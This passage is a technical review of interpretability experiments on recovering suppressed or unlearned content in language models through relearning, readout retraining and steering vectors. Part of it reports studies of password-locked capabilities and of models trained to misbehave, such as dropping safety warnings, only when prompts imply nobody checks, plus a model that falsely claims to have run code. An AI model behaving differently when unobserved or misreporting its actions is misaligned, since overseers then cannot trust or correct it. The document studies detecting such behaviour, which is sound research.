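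They applied this to Llama 3 8B with three kinds of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and questions on hazardous knowledge. Each test had 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$, with four options per question. They measured the result as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

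The recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient ascent with retain training, for RMU, and for training on wrong answers, as long as the unlearning had not noticeably damaged the rest of the model. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 42%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 79% of the knowledge beyond guessing had returned.

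The result was different for facts the model had learned in a short fine-tuning run. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, so that further training can really erase them. If so, studies that use invented authors may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from pretraining.

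Another possible explanation is that each person's birthday was suppressed separately, so that training on some people did nothing for the others. Deeb and Roger tested whether their method works in that case. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by training only the second half. This is a useful check because the first half still had to represent the birthdays, which were lost on the way to the output. They also made the model keep answering questions about other invented people, so it could not just refuse to give birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and training on $T$ brought it back to 83%.

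However, the method is sensitive to small flaws in the data. An earlier version of the birthday set listed a few names twice with different birth years, and the suppressed birthdays did come back with that version. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, they no longer did.

The multiple-choice format is a limitation for studying suppressed generation, because the model can select the right answer without having to produce it. A version for masked names would need free answers. One could fine-tune a masked model to write the names of half the invented authors, then describe the other authors and ask for their names. The questions must not contain these names, because fine-tuning could otherwise teach the model to copy them, and a copied name would not show what the model had already learned about the author.

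Success on such a test would rule out case 1, where the content is absent, but it would not show that the model already had a path from the description to the name. Fine-tuning on the first half could have taught the model a general way to get from descriptions to names that also worked for the second half, which would be a repair of case 2.

A negative result would be harder to interpret because, as Deeb and Roger warn, their test may miss facts that a model hides in separate places. Single-token words masked from the start of training are a clear example. Each word has its own badly placed readout row, and retraining some rows does not correct the others. The test would therefore give a negative result even if the hidden states at the writing position encoded every word perfectly.

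### Comparing with a model that never saw the content

A more direct way to get a baseline is to give the same fine-tuning to a model without the content. Deeb and Roger did this with a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. After training on $T$, its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Picking the best of several noisy scores on a few hundred questions could easily account for the small excess, so it need not mean that $T$ taught the model anything about $V$.

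A suitable comparison model is harder to find when the content comes from pretraining. Rathi and Radford trained one for medicine, which required a second pretraining run, and their masked and replaced models still differed in other ways besides whether their training text contained medical words. For an accidental weakness, such as bad counting, there may be no comparison model, since every language model is trained on text that contains numbers.

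A relearning test also needs the opposite control, a model that certainly has the content. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show a capability only when the prompt contains a password, then tried to elicit it without the password. According to a forum summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, while giving examples in the prompt or starting the model's answer worked moderately well. If a relearning test fails on a model like this, it can't be trusted elsewhere. But a password lock probably works like a single switch, so success here doesn't show that the test would find content suppressed word by word.

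### Retraining nine rows of the readout

The third design freezes most of the model, and its cleanest form trains only some rows of the readout matrix. If the model has separate input and output matrices, this training leaves every hidden state unchanged for a given text. So if the trained rows give the right answer on new examples, the last hidden state must already have contained that answer.

Garcia used this design in the counting experiments mentioned in the first section. The prompts describe a scene with several kinds of animals and end with a question such as "How many cats are in the passage? Answer with just the number." Probes had explained more than 99% of the variation in the true count ($R^2$ above 0.99), along directions almost perpendicular to the digit rows. Garcia then compared retraining the nine digit rows with a LoRA on the query and value matrices of the attention layers.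 These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| What was trained | Parameters | Best of nine digits | Best of all tokens | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Digit rows, to rank the digits | 36,864 | 60.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digit rows, to beat all tokens | 36,864 | not reported | 60.3% | not reported |
| LoRA on attention | 7.67 million | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

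The 0.0% for "best of all tokens" in the second row comes from a separate run with the same kind of repair. The 83.1% is the average of five runs that mixed counting with other tasks. Three runs trained on counting alone reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

Retraining the digit rows also worked on easier tasks. When the model had to choose among digits, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 98.0% for counting letters and from 57.7% to 99.2% for finding the length of a list. Retraining also worked in other models, such as Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy on counting animals rose from 11.0% to 58.2%.

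The new rows did not teach the model to count. Garcia repeated the procedure on school mathematics problems with single-digit answers, where probes had found almost no trace of the answer at the end of the question. Accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 12.8%. The contrast with counting fits the probe results. The count was already in the hidden state, which rules out case 2 at the position Garcia tested and suggests that case 3 explains at least part of the failure.

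Only the LoRA worked in free generation. Garcia concludes from this that the model also has a fault further up, in how attention carries the count towards the output, and that only changing attention repairs it. The data support this second conclusion much less well than the first.

### Why the repaired model wrote no digits

When answers could be up to eight tokens long, the original model almost always wrote a digit, and the digit was right in 25.5% of cases. With the new rows, it never wrote a digit. The repair had made digits less likely, probably because it fitted the nine rows only against each other. That objective did not require the right digit to score higher than a space or a line break.

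The new rows already fail at the first generated token when they compete with the whole vocabulary. The model produces that token from exactly the same hidden state that the next-token test uses, so Garcia's explanation that free generation leads the model into hidden states where the new rows don't work doesn't account for this failure. When Garcia allowed only digits during generation, accuracy was 59.2%, about the same as in the restricted test. So the repaired model ranks the digits fairly well against each other but scores them all too low against the rest of the vocabulary. This is case 4, and it resembles the YES/NO verdicts that one fitted threshold corrected.

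The rows that Garcia trained to beat all tokens should do much better in free generation. They rank the right digit first in 60.3% of cases, and greedy decoding always writes the top-ranked token, so about 60% of outputs should begin with the right digit. If so, changing the readout alone can produce correct counts in free text, and the contrast between 0% and 83.1% mostly reflects how Garcia trained the rows.

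A comparison of different LoRAs is also evidence against a specific fault in attention. In one run each, the LoRA on the query and value matrices reached 63.5% accuracy in free generation, and one on the MLP layers reached 96.0%. Garcia prefers the attention LoRA because the correct digit's median rank under the logit lens was 9, compared with 3,384 for the MLP LoRA. But at the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output. A model that writes the right number 96% of the time can't rank it in the thousands at the position where it writes it, so it must write the number at a later position than the one Garcia measured, unless the two tests used different prompts.

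The untouched model also never wrote a digit as its first token, although a digit nearly always followed within eight tokens. Garcia therefore examined a position where the model normally writes something other than a digit, so it isn't surprising that the readout doesn't express the count there. The count might be much better aligned with the readout one or two tokens later. Measuring the angle again just before the digit would show whether it is.

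### Does the angle explain the failure?

Garcia also tested everyday prompts, such as a short story about a park followed by a question about the number of dogs. In a chat format, the untouched model answered 88.7% of these correctly, even though the probe directions were just as close to perpendicular to the digit rows (average cosine 0.015). Garcia interprets this as evidence that the misalignment is general. But the model counts well on these prompts despite the misalignment, so the misalignment can't explain why it counts badly on others.

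One reason may be that the best probes read early layers, and later layers could still turn the count towards the digit rows. Another is that a probe's weights don't show how the hidden state moves as the count grows. If the average state moves by $d$ when the count rises by one, the logit of a digit with row $w$ changes by $d \cdot w$. A probe's weight vector can point in quite a different direction from $d$, because the probe also has to cancel out other variation in the states. Garcia estimated $d$ directly in the last few layers. The cosine between $d$ and the digit rows was 0.038, about three times the value for random directions (0.013), while the usual probe's weight vector had a cosine of 0.011.

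The accuracy of about 60% also needs explaining, because a classifier trained on last-layer states in another of Garcia's tests picked the right digit every time. Garcia argues that one count direction raises all the digit logits together and so can't single out one digit. But suppose the hidden state contains the count $c$ as one coordinate and a constant 1 as another. If digit $k$ has the row $(2k, -k^2)$, its logit is

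$$2kc - k^2 = c^2 - (c-k)^2$$

This is highest for the digit closest to $c$, so nine rows are enough to read the count from a single direction.

Garcia's other explanation is that digits for larger counts face stronger competition from other tokens, but this can't lower a score that compares only digits with each other. It also doesn't fit the results well, because accuracy was 92% for a count of 1, 31% for 7 and 72% for 9, although the digit 9 started from a lower rank in the vocabulary than 7 did. Ridge regression, which Garcia seems to have used to fit the rows, is known to have low accuracy in the middle of the range when the classes lie in order along a line. Training the rows by gradient descent raised accuracy only to 67.5%, so the fitting method explains at most part of the problem. Still, nine rows reached 99.9% on prompts in a chat format, so the limit of about 60% is unlikely to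 be a general property of the readout.

The more useful result for masked tokens is how far a repaired row carries over to new contexts. Garcia trained the digit rows on everyday prompts about five kinds of things, and the model chose the right digit for 65.2% of prompts about three other kinds, a gain of 52.9 percentage points. The same rows did not help at all on the artificial prompts. The model seems to encode the count in a different direction for each format, since the two formats' probe directions had a cosine of only 0.114. If a masked word behaves similarly, a row retrained on one kind of text could fail on another even though the hidden states carry the word in both.

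### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

The number of trained parameters gives only an upper limit on how much information fine-tuning can add. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure, in bits, how much it does add. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on an answer is the number of bits needed to encode that answer using the model's predictions. The lower the probability the model assigns to an answer, the more bits it takes.

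To compute excess description length (EDL), we go through the $n$ training examples once and add up the loss on each answer just before the model trains on it. From this we subtract what $n$ new examples would cost the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights before the model trains on example $i$, $\ell$ is the loss on that example's answer, $\theta^*$ is the final weights and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on new examples. The difference is the information the model has learned from the training data and can use on new examples. If the answers are random, the final model predicts new ones no better than it did before training, so EDL is about zero even if the model has memorised the whole training set.

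A small example shows how eliciting an existing ability differs from teaching a new one. Suppose there are 16 questions, each with a different answer. At first, the model gives all 16 answers equal probability for every question, so its loss on each is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.

In the eliciting case, the model already contains every answer but has 16 possible interpretations of the task, each leading to a different answer. The first example identifies the right interpretation. Later answers add no bits, so EDL stays at 4 bits however many examples follow.

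In the teaching case, the model knows none of the answers and learns each one when it first sees it. If examples arrive at random, the expected share of questions it still hasn't seen after $n$ examples is $s = (15/16)^n$, and the expected EDL is

$$4\,\big[16(1-s) - ns\big]$$

| Examples | Eliciting, total bits | Eliciting, bits per example | Teaching, total bits | Teaching, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
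| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 18.4 | 1.15 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.13 | 39.7 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.06 | 58.9 | 0.92 |

The total for teaching approaches 64 bits, or 4 bits for each of the 16 facts. Donoway and colleagues distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one by the bits per example, which fall from the start when training elicits an ability but rise before falling when it teaches one.

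They report these shapes in experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. When they taught a model multiplication first, a task that depended on it changed from the teaching pattern to the eliciting one, and the information the task needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure depends on what the model has already learned, because they changed that directly. The newer *Bits That Count* (2026) extends the experiments to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance.

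EDL depends on the optimiser and the learning rate, so its values are comparable only between models trained in the same way. Learning the answer format also adds bits. A model that has to begin with "The answer is" learns to do so within a few examples, which can hide the rising part of the teaching curve. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself. The same concern applies to Garcia's LoRA, which may have taught the model to begin with a digit as well as helping it to express the count.

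A more basic problem for suppressed generation is that a high EDL can't distinguish missing facts from many separate faults in the readout. Suppose the 16 answers are single-token names, masked from the start of training, and the hidden state at the writing position always identifies the right one. Only the readout rows are unusable, and training needs a separate example to repair each one. If one example per row is enough, the numbers are exactly those for teaching in the table, even though the model represented every name from the beginning. A low EDL is more informative, since 4 bits can't convey 16 unrelated facts.

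### How few parameters are enough

Limiting the number of trainable parameters gives a similar guarantee without tracking the loss. A hundred parameters stored at 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, whatever the training data contain. Donoway and colleagues had already used this idea in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They trained small random selections of a model's parameters and measured how much this closed the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands closed 95% of it. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve across tasks, model sizes and model families.

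Such a small number of parameters can't store a field of knowledge, so most of what the tests measured must already have been in the models. Part of the gap may be due to format, though, and a model can learn to answer with a single letter from very little information. The result also doesn't show where the block was. Garcia's nine rows have about as many parameters, all in the readout, whereas randomly chosen parameters lie mostly in the layers below, where a successful repair is compatible with cases 2, 3 and 4.

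Donoway and colleagues also relate EDL to the number of trainable parameters. Methods such as LoRA start to perform worse than full fine-tuning when they must absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in eliciting, or more than about 1 bit in teaching. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theory that predicts these thresholds.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, combine a limit on parameters with comparison models. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implies that nobody checks the answers. One version, for instance, then stops warning users about obvious dangers. Five control models were trained on the same prompts, but always to give the good answer. Ten prompt-based attacks without the trigger failed to distinguish the two groups.

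Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, without the trigger, and let training change only a random fraction of the parameters. None of the models learned the behaviour when the fraction was very small, and all of them did when it was large. In between, usually at 3% to 10%, the models with the hidden behaviour took it up much more readily than their controls. So whether fine-tuning can distinguish existing content from new content depends on how many parameters it can change. Full fine-tuning, which most relearning studies use, may hide a real difference.

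The method also detected behaviour that nobody had put into a model on purpose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only in response to unusual prompts. To compare behaviours, Kane and colleagues divided the score after training only some of a LoRA's parameters by the score after training all of them. With 5% of the parameters trained, this ratio was 0.64 for false claims of running code, and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Developers have probably trained the model against the last two behaviours, so these could be harder to learn for that reason and not merely because the model lacks a tendency towards them.

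The useful fraction of LoRA parameters is also hard to know in advance. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, needed 15% to 25% in a comparison with other models, but 5% was enough in a comparison with other behaviours. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives a wrong result. Their control models could already produce the behaviours and only lacked the tendency, which is a smaller difference than lacking the representation.

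The same procedure would suit the masked models. One could take a model trained with masked names and a twin that saw placeholders instead, and fine-tune both to write the names while varying how many parameters can change. Fine-tuning only the readout rows in one run and only the lower layers in another would help locate the fault. If changing the rows alone enabled the masked model, but not its twin, to write the names in new texts, the names must have been present at the writing position. If the masked model needed changes to the lower layers but far fewer trainable parameters than its twin, it probably had the names stored but never computed them where it had to write them.

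## Steering studies: whether a direction that can be read can also change the output

If steering makes a suppressed answer appear, the answer must have come from the existing weights, the prompt or the added vector. Success shows that the model could already produce the answer, but only if the vector did not contain it. A failure to make the answer appear is much harder to interpret.

### What the vector can supply

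Steering replaces the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ the strength. Researchers usually obtain $v$ as a difference of means, by averaging the hidden states over prompts where the model shows some behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts where it doesn't. They can also use the weight vector of a probe.

Leaving aside normalisation, adding a fixed vector $\alpha v$ at the last layer only adds a constant, $\alpha\, v \cdot w$, to each token's logit, where $w$ is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Adding the vector at an earlier layer can do more, because later layers may respond to it differently in different contexts.

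In the earlier two-dimensional example with $a = 0.5$, the model begins every answer with "She". Two vectors make it write "Roshni" when the question is about Rahman:

| Added vector | Question about Rahman | Question about Desmet | State with no author information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "She" | "She" | "She" |
| $(-2, 0)$ | "Roshni" | "Evelyn" | the two names tie |
| $(0, 4)$ | "Roshni" | "Roshni" | "Roshni" |

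The vector $(0, 4)$ produces "Roshni" whatever the state contains, so its success is not evidence of what the model represents. The vector $(-2, 0)$ favours neither name, so the right one appears only if the state already contains it. Steering restored answers to unlearned multilingual models in this second way, using the same vectors for every question. In the Jacobian-lens experiments, which exchanged "spider" for "ant", the intervention itself introduced the new concept. The result showed that the model uses such representations, but not that it would have produced the one for "ant" without the intervention.

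With $a = 0$, the vector $(0, 4)$ changes no logit, although a probe on the second coordinate still tells the authors apart perfectly. Steering can therefore fail even when the content is fully present. It can also fail because researchers chose the wrong layer, position or strength. The layer mattered in *Squish and Release* (2026), which patched hidden states to restore a suppressed safety response in 500 chains of prompts. Patching layers 0 to 23, eight at a time, never worked, whereas patching layers 24 to 31 worked in 468 of the 500.

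### Directions that read well and steer nothing

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether probe directions can steer a model's output at different points in training. The study used six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints of each, and four kinds of task in which the model must prefer one answer token. For each combination, Xun trained a probe, added its direction (scaled to length 1) to the probe's input hidden state, and measured how far the right answer's logit moved relative to its strongest rival's. Xun compared these shifts with those produced by random directions of the same length.

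The probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onwards in every model. The models' own logits caught up much later, and in the 12B model their AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training. Yet in 43 of the 48 pairs of model and checkpoint, steering along the probe direction had no more effect than a random edit. The other five fell outside the range that Xun used, not many more than the two or so expected from noise alone. However, four of the five effects were negative, meaning that steering towards the right answer made it less likely, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive effect, in the 12B model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

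This is good evidence that information can be read accurately from a direction that doesn't steer the output, but it isn't evidence that these models failed to express what they represented. By the end of training, the 2.8B model's logits ranked the answers with an AUC of 0.97, yet steering along the probe direction still had no effect, so the answer was reaching the output by some other route.

The probe scores also need to be compared with scores from an untrained model, but the earliest checkpoint was step 1,000. A model has learned very little by then, so near-perfect scores at that step may reflect the wording of the prompt, much as probe scores on randomly initialised BERT models did.

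The edits of length 1 also had very small effects, moving the answer score by at most 0.016 logits, while a typical random edit moved it by 0.033 in the 12B model. Xun reports that stronger edits had no effect either, but doesn't list the strengths. In the 12B model, the typical size of the states' component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so an edit of length 1 went from about 26 times that size to less than half of it.

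Xun deliberately used a single additive edit at one site so that the same test could be run at every model size and checkpoint. The preregistered hypotheses were that the time when steering begins to work would shift with model size or training, but the results were indeterminate. A replication on two OLMo-2 models pointed the same way, but under the preregistered rules it could count only as weak because it covered fewer than three sizes.

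### Discriminating inputs and steering outputs

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) name two properties that such studies tend to conflate. A discriminative direction separates hidden states according to some property of the input. A steering direction predictably changes the output when the hidden state moves along it. The same direction does not necessarily do both.

A direction that can be read can sometimes also change the output. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied the code fences that Gemma 2-2B-it puts around JSON. They subtracted the readout row for the fence from the row for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished the two kinds of output, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence every time. None of 100 random directions did so.

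On questions about invented places and events, a probe told invented entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 on, but adding the difference between the two groups' means made the model refuse less often and invent more. A vector built from the readout rows of words that typically open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", raised the refusal rate from 13% to 60% on 30 questions with plausible invented details. With it, the model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. The same vector was added for every question, so the distinction between invented and real things must have come from the model's own states. For many of the questions with invented details, refusal apparently ranked below another response, and raising its score was enough to make the model refuse.

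Galeone and colleagues also emphasise that the cosine between the detecting and refusing directions was small but consistent, between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. This is probably weak evidence about the models, because the researchers built both directions from short lists of hand-picked words, and the lists share "I", "It" and "The". Those shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11 if all readout rows were equally long and at right angles to each other.

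Sutter and colleagues are more concerned with the opposite error, in which an intervention succeeds although the model never uses the feature in question. Their simplest example starts with a model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add one neuron that records the subject's gender, $-1$ for masculine and $+1$ for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect any output.

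Let the first coordinate of a state be this neuron and the second be grammatical number, with negative values for singular. "The man" might then give $(-1, -0.5)$ and "the woman" $(1, -0.5)$, and the model continues both with "is". Now take the direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the two coordinates. The states have the components

$$(-1, -0.5)\cdot u = -\frac{1.5}{\sqrt 2} \qquad\qquad (1, -0.5)\cdot u = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt 2}$$

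To swap the woman's component into the man's state, we add the difference, $2/\sqrt{2}$, times $u$:

$$(-1, -0.5) + \frac{2}{\sqrt 2}\,u = (-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0,\ 0.5)$$

The number coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are". The gender neuron only determined how far the intervention pushed the number coordinate, but the result makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose the verb.

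The direction $u$ would also work as a probe, since it scores men and women on opposite sides of zero, and adding it would change the verb. Sutter and colleagues suspect that steering with probe directions can fail this way, but they did not test it. They do prove that a linear map can connect any discriminative direction to any steering direction, even if the two are perpendicular, provided the states are far enough apart relative to their spread.

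They then found such links in ordinary models. In Pythia-1B, a trained intervention made the subject's gender control whether the verb was plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a direction that seemed to encode the carried one in two-digit addition, and changing it altered the tens digit as expected. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other layers can compensate for a removal, so this small drop doesn't quite prove that the dimensions are unused.

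As a further check, Sutter and colleagues mapped the outputs as they moved states around in the two dimensions. The inputs differed along one diagonal, but the outputs changed along the other. For genuine number agreement, the singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. A steering study of masked names could use the same check. If moving a state from Rahman's cluster towards Desmet's changes the output only when the state also moves in an unrelated direction, the experimenters have created the connection between the clusters and the output themselves.

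### An ability that one vector did not release

In these examples, we don't know for certain that the model had the ability that steering was meant to release. Xun's *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) started from a transformer of 25.7 million parameters with a known suppressed ability. The model's task is to predict how one quantity changes if somebody sets another to a given value, but when the observed correlation in the prompt points the wrong way, its answer follows the correlation. Xun's earlier *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) showed that erasing the observational records from the prompt produced the right behaviour in 7 of 9 test worlds, so the context was suppressing the ability.

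Xun located the suppression by transplanting hidden states from a run without it. Replacing the states at the positions of the observational records in two middle layers restored an average of 89% of the missing shift in behaviour. This average covers 48 eligible worlds out of 608 screened.

Xun next tried to get the same result by adding a vector. For each prompt, Xun averaged the difference between the states with and without the records over all the record positions, and added this average back. Xun then regressed the model's estimated effects on the true ones. A perfect model would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, while a positive intercept means the estimates are shifted by a constant amount towards the misleading correlation.

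| Strength | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.572 |

Xun describes the intercept as moving in the right direction but falling short of the preregistered target of 0.08 or less. However, the intercept and slope both fell by about 31% at full strength and by 18% to 19% at half strength. The vector therefore seems to have shrunk all the model's estimates rather than partly releasing the correct ones. The model still got the sign wrong in 21 of the 27 worlds where the true effect was negative, compared with 25 before steering.

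In Xun's experiment, adding a single vector shared by all positions failed, but this doesn't establish Xun's broader conclusion that linear release as a whole is bounded at this site. At any one layer, adding the full difference between the two runs at each position is also an additive edit, and it would reproduce the transplant exactly. The shared vector discards whatever differed between positions, so the limit may lie in the averaging more than in linearity.

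An earlier version of the test produced a misleading null result. It used a detector to decide when to intervene, but the detector did not fire in any of the 2,400 generations that needed intervention, so the steered model was identical to the original. Xun first recorded this as an intervention that changed behaviour without helping, then corrected the error after checking the individual records.

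### Sending a probe's answer to the output

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, used a different vector for each question. They trained two linear probes on the same hidden state, a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. If $s_K$ and $s_P$ are the scores that the two probes give the options, and the columns of $W_P$ are the weights of the prediction probe, their method, KAPPA, sets

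$$h' = h + W_P\,(W_P^\top W_P)^{-1}(s_K - s_P)$$

This is the smallest change that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to the knowledge probe's. If the knowledge probe scores two options 3 and 1, and the prediction probe scores them 0 and 2, the prediction scores become 3 and 1. The rest of the computation then runs as usual. With the change applied at six layers, accuracy rose as follows, in per cent:

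| Benchmark and model | Unsteered | Difference of means | KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes), Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

KAPPA clearly changes the model's answers, but the new answers come from a probe trained on the correct labels, so its success can't by itself show that the model already represented them. On BBQ, the correct answer to about half of the questions is "undetermined". Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe in 38% to 51%. A probe could become considerably more accurate by learning that "undetermined" is often correct in this dataset. On tests of factual knowledge, such as science exams,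 the knowledge probes were hardly more accurate than the models, so there was almost no suppressed knowledge for steering to release.

Transfer to other material would be better evidence, but it was limited. Probes trained on one dataset often failed to help on another. Some transfers worked, such as from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age. These two datasets use different answer symbols, so the method does more than favour particular letters. Free answers matter most for suppressed generation, and the gains there were small. When Qwen2.5 7B answered freely, with probes trained on multiple-choice questions, its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

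### Missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a larger gap and less success in closing it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled concepts, 400 short medical cases, including 144 hazards that needed urgent attention. Qwen flagged 45% of the hazards, while a probe on its hidden states separated them from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. To correct the misses, the researchers tried steering vectors, the best of which were differences of means between the hazards Qwen had flagged and those it had missed.

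| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Flagged hazards lost | Random control (corrected, lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Setting sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Difference of means, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Difference of means, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
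| Difference of means, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

At strength 5, steering with the layer 23 vector produced a net gain of 10 cases, while steering with a random vector produced a net loss of 6, so the direction probably matters. Basu and colleagues conclude that steering can't reliably turn near-perfect internal knowledge into correct answers.

The AUC may greatly overstate the model's knowledge of hazards. A physician wrote half of the cases, and 132 of those 200 were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 were hazards. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would reach an AUC of 0.83. The main results don't give the probe's score within each half.

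The model may have flagged many of the hazards counted as missed. Basu and colleagues searched the answers for keywords, which overlooked urgent advice in the third person, such as telling staff to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 misses were probably correct answers that used different wording. Basu and colleagues argue that this error affects steered and unsteered answers alike. But they also built the steering vectors using the labels from the keyword search, so the vectors may partly encode a way of phrasing advice.

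The sparse autoencoder edit did not change a single verdict, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the result would be the same if it had never taken effect.

### How often steering misses what is there

We can estimate how often steering fails on abilities that a model certainly has. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to do the job of worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts with examples, and the researchers add it to the model's activations on a prompt without any. A task vector replaces a hidden state. The tasks were simple, such as giving a word's antonym or translation. Accuracy with five examples in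 the prompt shows how much of the ability a vector could have brought out.

With the original settings, function vectors reached at least half of the five-example accuracy in 47% of the combinations of model and task. After a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, they did so in 76%, and task vectors did so in 69%. Function vectors reached at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of combinations before the search and 52% after it, compared with 35% for task vectors. Testing only the original settings would therefore have missed many vectors that work, but about a quarter of the combinations stayed below half of the five-example accuracy even after the search. These figures are optimistic because the researchers report the best settings for each case.

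The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and translation out of English was particularly hard to steer. The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. It helped the first Llama model, on which it was originally tested, but hardly any of the newer ones. Positive or negative steering results from only one or two models, which are all that most of the studies here report, are therefore weak evidence about other models.

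Some of the variation in steering reliability is predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared difference-of-means vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in one Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. Reading and steering are thus related on average, but Braun's tests used questions with two options, and Galeone and colleagues found that a vector can separate examples perfectly and still push the output the wrong way.

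### What counts as reconnection

In fine-tuning studies, the evidence for reconnection is that content returns after too little training for the model to have learned it, or that the model recovers facts the training data could not teach. In a steering study, the evidence can be that adding a vector that doesn't contain the content makes the model produce it. These criteria can give different results for the same model because fine-tuning and steering repair different faults.

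| Intervention | Outranked | Misaligned | Not computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector for all prompts, last layer | Yes | No | No |
| One vector for all prompts, earlier layer | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A vector computed by a trained probe (KAPPA) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retraining the readout rows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning earlier layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

KAPPA is closer to a retrained readout than to ordinary steering. For a question with four options, its two probes together have about 29,000 fitted parameters per layer in Qwen2.5 7B, not far below the 36,864 in Garcia's nine rows for digits. Both methods learn a new linear readout of the hidden state from labelled answers, so both need tests on material they could not have learned from those labels.

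Adding a vector at an earlier layer can also start a computation that the model was not performing, as function vectors do when they make a model translate without being asked. If this kind of steering succeeds, it shows that the weights can produce the content, but not that the content was already at the writing position. Fine-tuning can also build the missing computation, so Basu and colleagues expect it to succeed where steering fails. It would then repair more failures than steering, but its success would be less useful for distinguishing a missing representation from a blocked readout.

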